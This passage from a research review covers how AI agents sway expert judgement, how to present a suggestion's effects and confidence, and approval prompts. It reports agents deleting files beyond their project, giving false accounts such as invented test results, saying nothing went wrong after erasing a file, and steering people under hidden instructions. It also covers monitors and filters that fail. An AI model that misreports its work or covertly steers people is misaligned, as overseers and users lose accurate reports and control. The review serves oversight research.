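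Expertise may help more when people use it to break a task into parts. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Iqbal (2026) reports on 20 professionals who used the same AI agent for the same data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the work into parts and examined the agent's output, but finished less. With so few participants, this is only suggestive, but counting finished tasks would have ranked the experts below people who had checked less.

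### When both options are defensible

In all of these cases, someone could in principle say which suggestions were right, but many expert decisions have more than one reasonable answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (October 2026) reports a randomised trial testing the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the important decisions themselves.

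*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) describes how 50 analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Each analyst had to estimate the programme's benefit and recommend whether to extend it to all farms or end it. They had to make four analytical decisions, which Turner (2026) lists in *AI advice and expert judgment*: whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, which of two statistical methods to use for comparing farms, whether to assess all member farms or only those enrolled, and whether to weight farms equally or by output.

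For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to switch to the other if the data clearly supported it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips. If the agent had no influence on them, they would have agreed with it about half the time.

People agreed with the agent 86% of the time, so they were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent supported it (86% versus 14%). If each decision either followed the agent or was independent of it, 72% would have followed the agent, and half of the remaining 28% would have matched the option it supported by chance.

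The agent also swayed analysts who had already taken a side. When it disagreed with them, they switched in 60% of cases, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate that the agent's disagreement made switching 53 percentage points more likely. In 77% of decisions, however, the agent gave its view first, so the analyst had no stated position for it to overturn. In 39% of all decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

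The evidence on the final recommendation is weaker. The agent also favoured one recommendation, chosen by coin flip, and this shifted the analysts' choices by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But the agent's preferences on the four earlier decisions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory and needs confirming. If the result replicates, an agent can largely determine a conclusion by influencing the choices that lead to it, without arguing for the conclusion itself.

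Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Their explanations are poor evidence of why they chose as they did, because many would have given the opposite argument if the coin had landed the other way. They weren't necessarily hiding anything, since someone persuaded by a good argument may reasonably give the argument without its source.

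This is hard to call overreliance, since both options were defensible and, by the usual measure, the analysts made no mistake by agreeing. They may even have benefited from the agent's help. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news article on the trial, reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65.

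Letting an agent choose between equally good options saves time and does no harm, but these options, though reasonable, were not interchangeable. Yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost measure different things, and the cooperative might care about only one of them. A reviewer looking for errors would find none, and might take the analyst's signature as a sign of independent judgment. The problem grows if many teams use the same agent. KIberblick reports that the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs when the researchers gave it no preference. Analysts who seemed to agree independently could therefore all be repeating one program's choices.

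Researchers can measure overreliance on advice by designing choices that have a best answer. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 participants made choices such as which fitness tracker to buy. Each choice had one option designed to be best and three designed to be worse. AI advisers with a hidden aim of promoting a worse option raised the odds that people preferred a worse option roughly five- to eightfold. In the financial scenarios, 87% of participants called one kind of misleading adviser helpful, and 79% said the same of the other. Satisfaction is therefore no better than the acceptance rate as a test of whether people decide well.

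Several limits affect how far the Anthropic trial's 86% applies elsewhere. The researchers told the agent to argue for one side, which may have made it more persuasive than an ordinary agent. The trial used only one task, with synthetic data, and the participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming. Nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis, although IT之家 reports that neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the effect. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had begun. The results also don't distinguish analysts whom the agent persuaded from those who just went along with it.

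KIberblick attributes the agent's influence to its one-sided arguments, since the agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that agents give the best argument for each option or ask for the person's view first. The trial tested neither proposal, but the case for the other option would at least show the analyst that there was a choice to make. A confidence level such as "80% confident" would mean little when that choice is whether to measure yield by land or by cost.

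## Expected effect: what will happen if the suggestion is followed

A suggestion's expected effect is the difference between what will happen if the person follows it and what will happen if they don't. In the release example, it is a drop of at least three percentage points in failed checkouts, from near 4% to below 1%.

People can't observe both what happens when they follow a suggestion and what would have happened if they hadn't. After a rollback, for example, the engineer sees how the old version performs but can only estimate how the new one would have performed over the same minutes. The estimate is easy if the failure rate had held steady at 4% for an hour and dropped within two minutes of the rollback. If the rate was already falling, the engineer may never know whether the rollback helped.

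The forecast also depends on the diagnosis. Undoing the release cuts failures by at least three points if the release is at fault, and has no effect on them if it isn't. At 80% confidence the average is 2.4 points, which neither case would produce. The break-even rule also requires the benefit and the probability as separate numbers, so an effect statement should give the change that follows if the diagnosis is correct and what happens if it is wrong.

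### Good and bad effect statements

Software often shows the action, the reasons or a severity label in place of the expected effect. The action describes what the program will do, but not what will change for the engineer's customers. Reasons support the diagnosis without showing that the remedy will work. A severity label, such as the "critical" on a hospital card, ranks the problem and doesn't show how much the suggestion will help. A suggestion for a critical problem can barely improve it.

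| Statement | What the engineer learns |
|---|---|
| "Restore version 41 on all servers" | The action |
| "Most failures occur on the new checkout page" | A reason to suspect the release |
| "Critical" | That the problem is serious |
| "Checkouts will improve" | The direction of the change, but not its size or timing |
| "Failed checkouts will fall from 4% to below 1% within ten minutes" | The size and timing, but not what happens otherwise or what else will change |

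A better statement would be "Rolling back the release should cut failed checkouts from 4% to below 1% within ten minutes. Without the rollback, they will probably stay near 4%. If the payment company is at fault, the rollback will not help. New discount codes will stop working until the team reinstalls the release, which takes fifteen minutes. Reinstalling it will not bring back customers who left because their code failed."

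A program is most likely to leave out the last two sentences. An assistant that monitors checkouts has data on checkouts, and discount codes are outside the problem it is meant to solve. If a suggestion doesn't mention side effects, the reader can't tell whether there are none or the program didn't look for any. Writing "Effect on orders in progress: not checked" is more useful than leaving a blank.

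### Plan, reasoning and projected outcome

The better statement has over sixty words, which is a lot for someone in a hurry. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, written for the US Army Research Laboratory, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed a model of what a machine should show the person supervising it. Many later experiments use this model. It builds on human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which people notice what is around them, understand what it means and anticipate what comes next.

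The model has three levels of information. The first is the plan, meaning the machine's current state, its goals and the action it proposes. The second is the machine's reasoning, including the constraints it took into account. The third is the projected outcome, meaning the predicted consequences, the chance of success and the uncertainty about both. For the shop's assistant, the plan is to undo the release, and the reasoning is that most failures occur on the new checkout page. The projected outcome is the predicted fall in failures, along with the warning about the payment company.

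In Endsley's account, each level depends on the one before, but Chen and colleagues did not think a display always needs all three. They suggested that the proposed action and projected outcome may be enough when time is short, which would favour showing effects over explanations. However, Bhaskara (2017) pointed out in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* that nobody had tested this suggestion.

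Chen and colleagues did not expect more information to always raise trust, because a person who can see how an unreliable machine works should trust it less.

The model's top level, the projected outcome, combines a prediction with the uncertainty about that prediction. Experimenters have separated the two in different ways, which makes the research hard to interpret, because two studies that both report on this level may have shown people quite different information.

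### Experiments with uncrewed vehicles

The best-known test is *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). Participants defended a military base with a simulated team of air, ground and sea vehicles. For each mission, software recommended plan A and offered plan B as the alternative. Each participant completed eight missions on each of three displays. By design, the recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intentions.

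The simplest display showed only the plan. Another added the software's reasoning about factors such as speed and coverage. The fullest also showed uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. The table gives the results that Bhaskara reports, except that the first row is calculated from the differences between displays.

| Display | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected |
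|---|---|---|
| Plan | about 76% | about 55% |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

With only the plan, participants chose correctly in about 68% of missions, little better than the 62.5% they would have got by accepting every recommendation. With the fullest display, they chose correctly in about 86%. Their ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones, measured as d′, rose from roughly 0.8 with the plan alone to 1.6 with an intermediate display and 2.1 with the fullest, so they did not simply become more cautious. They also did not take longer to answer or report a heavier workload.

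The statement of uncertainty mainly helped people reject bad plans, probably because it showed them where to look. Someone who reads that the effect of fog is unknown, for example, can search the intelligence reports for fog. But the fullest display did not include a prediction of what would happen if the person followed the plan. The experiment is therefore good evidence for showing reasons and uncertainty, but only indirect evidence for showing expected effects.

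*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) came closer, with a similar base-defence task. In the 2016 version of this work that Bhaskara reviews, every display included the software's reasoning. One also showed each plan's predicted success on time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage. The fullest added uncertainties and the assumptions the software had made to deal with them, such as that a search would be short. People accepted correct recommendations least often when they saw only the reasoning and most often when they saw everything, but Stowers's team did not report whether the differences were statistically significant.

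*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), reports the later results. As in Mercado's experiment, people gave more correct answers as the display showed more information, but this time they also answered more slowly.

Users did not necessarily like the information that helped them. In the 2016 version, they rated the display with predictions most usable and the display that added uncertainty least usable. *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, which covers two studies of this kind, also warns that showing uncertainty may reduce both usability and trust. But lower trust may be an improvement when the software is wrong in three cases out of eight.

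Other experiments on predicted outcomes have had mixed results. Bhaskara describes one by Selkowitz and colleagues in which participants monitored a robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. Those who saw its predicted use of resources understood its reasoning and its future state better than those who saw only its reasons. In an experiment by Wright and colleagues, participants planned routes for soldiers and a robot. They used more fuel when the display also predicted how each route would affect total resources than when it gave only the reasoning.

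Extra detail can cancel the benefit of a good explanation. In a later convoy experiment by Wright's team, people wrongly accepted route changes less often when the software gave its reason, such as dense fog in the area. When it also gave the age of the fog report, the improvement disappeared. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, call the added information superfluous, but the age of a report is surely relevant to whether the fog is still there. Participants may not have known what to conclude from it. "The report is an hour old, and the fog has probably cleared" would have stated the consequence instead of leaving them to infer it.

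### Mixed results overall

Van de Merwe and colleagues found 17 experiments on how much a machine should reveal. In six of them, people responded to a machine's proposals. Fuller displays generally helped people accept correct proposals and reject wrong ones, and none of the studies that measured decision accuracy found a decline. Response times rose in one experiment, fell in two and stayed the same in another. Twelve of the 17 studies used people who were not experts in the task, typically students or local residents.

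Skraaning and Jamieson ran three experiments with licensed nuclear plant operators, reported in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. Operators performed better when the screens showed what the automatic controls of individual components were doing. The benefit disappeared when software ran whole procedures by itself and separate screens showed its activities. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, operators in that case detected fewer deviations in the plant, perhaps because the extra screens drew their attention away from it. AI agents are more like the software that ran whole procedures than the component controls, so designers cannot assume that showing more of an agent's activity will help.

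People also don't always want more information. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 150 missions. Software recommended one and was right 80% of the time. A basic display showed how much weight the software gave to travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. A fuller display also showed which vehicle the software rated better on each factor and how conditions such as rain would change the scores. For 50 missions, the students could choose the display.

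Participants chose the fuller display on 39% of those missions in the first experiment (73 participants) and 43% in the second (88 participants). In the first experiment, they chose it more often for missions they had rated as difficult. Telling them that a mistake would cost them more of their bonus made no clear difference to how often they chose it (40% against 37%). Their decisions were no more accurate when they could choose a display than when the researchers assigned one.

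Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled these two experiments with four earlier ones. With the fuller display, people decided faster and accepted more of the right recommendations, but they did not reject more of the wrong ones. They also became more willing to agree with the software in general. In Mercado's experiment, by contrast, the largest gain was in rejecting wrong plans.

The content of the displays may explain the difference. Mercado's fullest display identified information the software lacked, while Tatasciore's showed the software's calculations, including the mistaken ones. When the software failed to account for the rain, its chart left the rain out too. People could see the error by comparing the chart with the map, but otherwise the detailed forecast looked as convincing as a correct one.

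### Prompts that show commands

Approval prompts for AI agents often show the proposed command without stating its expected effect, so the user has to work out what the command will do.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of AI agents misusing their access to people's files. The reports covered 13 products, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and most came from software projects' issue trackers. In 158 reports, an agent had done harm. Another 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm.

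Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 reports. Some commands were too long for most users to understand. Others were short but didn't show what they would do. For example, the effect of a command to run a set-up script depends on what the script contains, so even an expert who reads the prompt carefully cannot predict it. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, partly because they had tired of the prompts.

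Software that screens commands has the same difficulty. In 52 reports, a filter failed because it examined the wording of a command rather than its effect. Many different commands can delete a file, and a filter that blocks one may allow the others. A command that is harmless with one set of options can also be destructive with another.

The missing information mattered because the effects were often wide and lasting. Zhong and colleagues assessed the 207 reports of harm or demonstrated attacks, excluding those where the relevant facts were unknown. In 42%, the effects reached files outside the project the agent was working on. In 40%, the user permanently lost some or all of the affected data, or could not reverse the damage for another reason.

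These percentages come from people with complaints, so they do not measure how often agents do harm. The figure of 31 also does not measure how many incidents a better prompt would have prevented. A user who had seen "deletes 4,000 files outside this project" might have refused, but Zhong and colleagues did not test this.

### Approving an action by its consequences

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether better prompts change what people approve. It focuses on requests that look harmless on their own. For example, sending a file to an approved recipient breaks the user's instructions if the agent built the file from data the user wanted to keep private. The final request doesn't reveal this because the evidence is in earlier steps.

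Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, each reviewed twelve requests from an agent, six harmless and six unsafe. The researchers assigned twenty people to each of four displays. The simplest gave a short description of the action. Another gave its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. A third added the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done.

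Hossain and colleagues designed the fourth display, which contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the consequence of the action. One sentence above the buttons stated what the file was made from and where it would go. The display highlighted the events behind that sentence, and the reviewer could open them. The display left the reviewer to judge whether the action broke the instructions.

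| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Details, instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Unsafe approvals fell by more than half from the first display to the last, while the median time doubled from 16.3 to 33.2 seconds. People also refused more of the harmless requests, so some of the improvement came from general caution. But they also got better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones, with d′ rising from about 1.26 to 1.77. Participants who saw the log or the consequence display reported a much heavier workload than those who saw the short description.

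The first and last displays differ in both the amount of information and its arrangement. Only comparing the last two isolates the effect of arrangement, because they contain the same facts. People approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the consequence display. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, Hossain and colleagues estimate a reduction of 7.9 percentage points. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true difference under their statistical model, runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

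The consequence sentence may therefore have prevented many unsafe approvals, or none. The evidence better supports the conclusion that people need the facts in some form, since unorganised facts alone accounted for 22.5 points of the 30.8-point fall in unsafe approvals. The evidence that organising the facts saves time is a little stronger than the evidence that it prevents unsafe approvals. Reviewers with the consequence display were about 5.4 seconds faster than those with the log, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0 seconds.

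The consequence display did not help when the problem depended on a chain of several earlier steps. In these cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence compresses such a chain too much, and that reviewers may need to see the individual steps.

The study also made unsafe requests far more common than they usually are. If only 10 requests in 1,000 were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the experiment, replacing the short description with the consequence display would prevent about three unsafe approvals. It would also add about 58 refusals of harmless requests and nearly five hours of reading. That would be worthwhile if an unsafe action could expose customers' records, but not if it could only misplace a draft. People who rarely see an unsafe request would probably read less carefully, so the display would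 prevent fewer unsafe approvals but also add fewer refusals and less reading time.

### Who writes the effect statement

Hossain's volunteers saw consequence statements that were always correct. In ordinary use, a program has to produce these statements, and the simplest choice is the agent that proposes the action. It has access to its own goal and can describe any kind of effect in plain language. But if it has misinterpreted the task, it will probably misdescribe the effect as well.

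The incident reports show how poor such accounts can be. Zhong and colleagues found that in 68% of the reports where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In another 11%, the agent gave a false account, such as invented test results. Immediately after erasing a file, one agent reported that no problems had occurred. These agents were describing past events and could have checked the facts. A forecast is unlikely to be more reliable, since the agent has to make it before the event.

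An agent's account can also mislead by omission, which is hard to notice because every sentence in it may be true. If an agent reports that it has moved the customer records but doesn't mention that one file was missing, the user may approve deleting the originals.

Labels written in advance don't depend on the agent. The Model Context Protocol lets a tool's maker mark it as read-only or destructive, and also as idempotent, which means that repeating the same request has no further effect. If an agent receives no reply and tries again, a request to set a price to €20 still leaves it at €20, but a request to take €20 off could lower the price twice.

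Such a label describes a tool in general, but the user is approving one particular use of it. "Destructive" applies equally to deleting an empty temporary folder and deleting the customer database. The label may also be wrong, either because the tool's maker is dishonest or because they added a feature and forgot to update it. Under the protocol, labels are therefore only hints, and programs should not rely on them unless they come from a trusted source. A label can justify an extra check, but the user still needs a statement of what this action will change.

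A more reliable source is a record kept by software that the agent can't alter. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that logs what the agent does and tracks which files it made from which others. In a separate test without human reviewers, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 unsafe actions, missed seven and reported that it had too little information to judge the other six. It raised five false alarms on 120 harmless actions. It caught 86% of violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 64% when part of the log was missing.

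The same monitor can block actions as well as describe them. With blocking on, one agent took unsafe actions in 6 of 120 test runs, down from 52 without it, and completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks, down from 104. When the monitor can detect a violation with confidence, blocking it may be safer than describing it to a person who has a one-in-four chance of approving it anyway. People are more useful when the monitor lacks information, provided the prompt identifies what is missing.

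Even with a complete record, it can be hard to tell which parts matter. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, gave language models records of real programming sessions, cut off just before the user objected to one of the agent's decisions, and asked them to find the decision the user should have checked. Even with a method that grouped related evidence, the best score was about 0.52 out of 1. A monitor that summarises a long session may therefore leave out the effect the user would have objected to. Hossain and colleagues recognise a related danger, that people will trust a confident summary even when it is wrong, but they have not yet tested how people respond to false summaries.

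A dry run avoids much of this guesswork by listing what a command would change without making the changes. YoloFS, a file system that Zhong and colleagues built, instead runs the command but holds the changes back from the real files until the user accepts them. The user can first see which files the command added, changed or deleted, regardless of what the agent said.

The agent can inspect these results too. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other three, the agent left the changes in place because they appeared to serve its goal, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it, and users answered fewer prompts.

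Holding changes back works only for effects that software can contain. Reading a password can't be undone, so YoloFS requires approval before an agent can access sensitive files. YoloFS also can't hold back an email that the agent sends through an outside service. Holding changes back also shows only their direct effects. A dry run of the rollback could list every file that would return to its earlier version, but it wouldn't show whether customers would then be able to pay.

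The engineer could find that out with a small trial, if the shop can run both versions side by side. Suppose the shop handles 200 checkouts a minute and sends a tenth of them to the old version for five minutes, which makes 100 checkouts. If the release is not at fault, about four of them should fail, and the chance that none fails is under 2%. If the release is at fault and the old version fails only 0.5% of the time, the chance of no failures is about 61%. A trial without failures would therefore raise the assistant's confidence that the release is at fault from 80% to about 99%. The other customers would still be using the new version, so the engineer could compare the two versions over the same five minutes.

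## What a confidence figure means

The shop assistant's 80% is its confidence that last night's release caused the failures. Undoing a faulty release doesn't always stop the failures. For example, the new version may have left damaged orders in the database that also make the old version fail. If undoing a faulty release stops the failures in 70% of cases, the chance that the suggestion helps is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

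The earlier calculations assumed that the remedy always works when the diagnosis is right. Without that assumption, the average gain from undoing the release falls from €10,000 to 0.56 × €20,000 − €6,000 = €5,200. The engineer should still accept, because 0.56 is above the break-even probability of 0.30. But if the assistant were only 40% confident in its diagnosis, the chance of success would be 0.28, and an engineer who compared the 40% with 0.30 would wrongly accept.

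The size of the effect is also a separate claim. If the remedy has a 56% chance of working, and failures drop below 1% nine times out of ten when it does, the chance that the whole forecast comes true is 0.56 × 0.9, or about 50%. A single probability suits a claim that is either true or false, but for the size of an effect a range is more useful, such as "if the remedy works, there is a 90% chance that failures will fall by between 2.5 and 3.7 percentage points".

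An AI agent's confidence figure can refer to one step or to the whole task. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) describes software that predicts whether an agent's next piece of code will run without an error. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes agents trained to predict, at every step, whether the task will eventually succeed. A command that deletes the wrong folder can run without an error, so a high figure for one step doesn't mean the task is likely to succeed.

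### Calibration and resolution

Let b be the figure that a machine attaches to a claim, and let Y be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The machine is perfectly calibrated if, for every figure b that it uses,

P(Y = 1 | figure = b) = b.

Researchers rarely have enough cases at each exact confidence figure to test whether it matches the share of claims that were true, so they group similar figures into bands. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the mean figure in a band and the share of its claims that were true, with more weight given to bands that contain more claims.

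Resolution is how much the share of true claims varies from band to band. A common measure subtracts the overall share of true claims from each band's share, squares the differences and averages them, weighting each band by the number of claims in it. The measure is zero if claims are true equally often in every band.

Two invented assistants illustrate the difference. Each makes 100 suggestions, and 80 are right. For simplicity, the confidence figure here is the chance that a suggestion helps.

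| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Figures | 80% on all 100 | 95% on 80 of them, 20% on the other 20 |
| Right suggestions | 80 | 76 of the 80 and 4 of the 20 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.09 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Average gain if the engineer accepts everything above 0.30 | €10,000 | €10,400 |

Both assistants are perfectly calibrated, but A's figures can't help the engineer choose which suggestions to reject. The engineer has to accept all of them, refuse all of them or check each one. With B, the engineer can refuse the 20 doubtful suggestions or spend the available time checking them.

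The Brier score is the average of (b − Y)², so lower is better. It equals a penalty for poor calibration, minus resolution, plus a term that depends only on how often the claims are true (0.16 for both assistants). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right suggestion has a higher figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It does not measure calibration, and a value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

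Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor resolution. If B had labelled its two groups 99% and 90%, a team with records of past suggestions could correct the labels to 95% and 20%. But relabelling can't separate A's right suggestions from its wrong ones.

### Calibrated on average, wrong for one kind of case

A figure can also be right overall and wrong for a particular kind of problem. Suppose that of 100 suggestions marked "80%", 60 concern faulty releases and 40 concern payments. If 54 of the first group and 26 of the second are right, the total is 80 and the assistant passes a calibration test. But its suggestions are right 90% of the time for releases and 65% for payments, so an engineer with a payment fault relies on a figure that is 15 points too high.

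Real models show the same unevenness. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 language models 200 multiple-choice questions of four kinds. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about spatial puzzles and recalling exact words from books. It was slightly underconfident on questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

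A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires the figures to be calibrated within each of many groups at once. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) describes algorithms that adjust a model's figures group by group until they meet this standard. Someone has to choose the groups, and each group needs many past cases. With only 40 payment faults, the measured 65% could be off by about 15 points either way by chance alone.

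### Where a language model's figure comes from

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The simplest confidence measures combine these probabilities over an answer. They take little compute, but they measure how likely the wording is, and the model may divide its probability between two wordings of the same claim, such as "The release is at fault" and "last night's deployment caused this". *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* also points out that the most capable agents in use run on companies' servers and don't give outsiders the token probabilities.

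Another method runs the model several times and counts how often the answers agree. If eight of ten runs identify the release as the cause, the confidence figure is 80%. The method needs only the model's answers, and refined versions group them by meaning so that different wordings don't count as disagreement. But ten runs take ten times as much compute, which is too much for every step of a long task. Agreement also can't reveal an error that the model makes every time, such as misreading the same line of the log.

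The third method is to ask the model for a number. This works with any model and takes a single run, so most recent measurements use it. ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that the number may partly reflect the prompt's wording and how the model follows instructions, rather than any underlying uncertainty.

Developers can also train a model to give better numbers. The training needs a score that is best when the number is honest, and the Brier score has this property. If an agent succeeds with probability q and gives the figure p, its expected penalty is

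q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p equals q. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time has an average penalty of 0.24 if it gives 60% and 0.33 if it gives 90%.

Earlier work of this kind trained confidence in a single answer or a single step. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* scores the agent's confidence at each step against the final outcome of the task. The training method already has the agent attempt each task several times, so recording successes and failures requires no extra attempts. In the paper's tests, the training made a weak agent's confidence a reliable early sign of success or failure.

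A separate program can also supply the figure. In *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?*, a draft model reads only the agent's text and predicts which code would fail to run. This cut execution errors by 6 to 8 percentage points and average token costs by 14% to 19%. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) trains a calibrator on features of an agent's whole run, such as how uncertain the early steps were and how confidence changed. It also explains that agents are harder to calibrate than models that answer one question because tools and outside systems add uncertainty, and because each example for the calibrator requires an expensive run that someone then has to evaluate.

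### How accurate the figures are

Three studies measured how often current models were right when they gave a high confidence figure. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open mathematics problems in geometric analysis and estimate its chance of solving each. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 100 difficult software tasks and had the same models judge the finished code. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested six models on 41 questions about a large folder of invented financial documents. The Sánchez rows below cover only answers given with at least 90% confidence.

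| Model and task | Average figure | Actually right | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, open mathematical problems | 62% | 10% | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, finished code | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, finished code | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, finished code | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, document questions | 98% | 81% | Not given |
| Claude Fable 5, document questions | 94% | 89% | Not given |

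The mathematical result shows how poor calibration and useful resolution can go together. The model solved nine of the 87 problems that remained after an audit, with proofs checked by computer, whereas its confidence figures implied about 54. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the roughly 0.09 it would have scored by giving every problem a 10% chance. But its figures gave some guide to which problems to try first, which a uniform 10% would not have done. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher (24%) and five of the other 70 (7%), although nine successes are too few to measure this difference precisely. Part of the overconfidence may come from selection, because the model listed only problems it gave at least a 50% chance, which favours those it had overrated.

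The coding agents had both faults. Gemini gave figures near 100% to almost everything. Telling the models to look for bugs before judging the code lowered their confidence and brought it closer to the truth. But GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell by almost the same amount on code that worked (11 points) as on code that failed (12 points), so the instruction didn't help distinguish working code from failing code. Kaddour and colleagues corrected this model's figures more effectively with a formula fitted to its past results, which cut the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. The formula keeps the cases in the same order, so AUROC stayed at 0.58. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell further on failing code than on working code, though these differences could be due to chance.

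On the document questions, GPT-5.6 Sol behaved much like assistant A. When its folder held only the relevant documents, it gave all 123 answers a confidence figure of 90% or more, and 83% of them were right. Fable 5's figures better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Under the same conditions, it was right 95% of the time when it gave a figure of 90% or more and 65% when it gave 80% to 89%. In a later audit, Sánchez found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, so the true overconfidence is probably smaller than it appears in the table.

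Models can do much better on short questions. In ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as a person with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the 0.1875 they would have scored by guessing at random and always giving 25% confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated, but its Brier score matches the top-ranked model's to three decimal places. The difference between accuracy and calibration is clearer lower in the ranking, where some reasonably accurate models scored worse than random guessing.

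During a long task, how well a confidence figure separates right answers from wrong ones depends heavily on when the agent gives it. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five openly available models answer hard research questions by searching the web, and collected a confidence figure at every step. At the last step, the figures separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no measure scored above 0.60, whether it used stated numbers or token probabilities, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70.

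Li and colleagues attribute this to changes of direction. On one set of questions, 87% of runs changed direction at least once, and the average was 8.5 changes per run. In one example, an agent looked for a headmaster who later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, then jumped to 85% when it found the right man. The early figures described lines of search it had since abandoned. Li and colleagues therefore recommend letting an agent finish and starting again if its final confidence is low. That advice is of little use if a step can do damage. Approval prompts also typically appear in the middle of a task, when these figures are least informative.

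The final figures in Li's study were far better than those of Kaddour's coding agents, whose AUROC after finishing was between 0.51 and 0.58. The difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap. An agent that finds a candidate headmaster can check him against every clue in the question, while code can look correct and still fail a test that the agent hasn't seen. Kaddour's models did slightly better when they judged a task before writing any code (0.53 to 0.64), perhaps because seeing plausible code raised their confidence, but the samples were too small to be sure.

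For two of the models, Li's study also compared stated numbers with agreement among eight runs. The stated numbers were usually better, but agreement was better on a set of expert-level academic questions.

### What developers ask of their models

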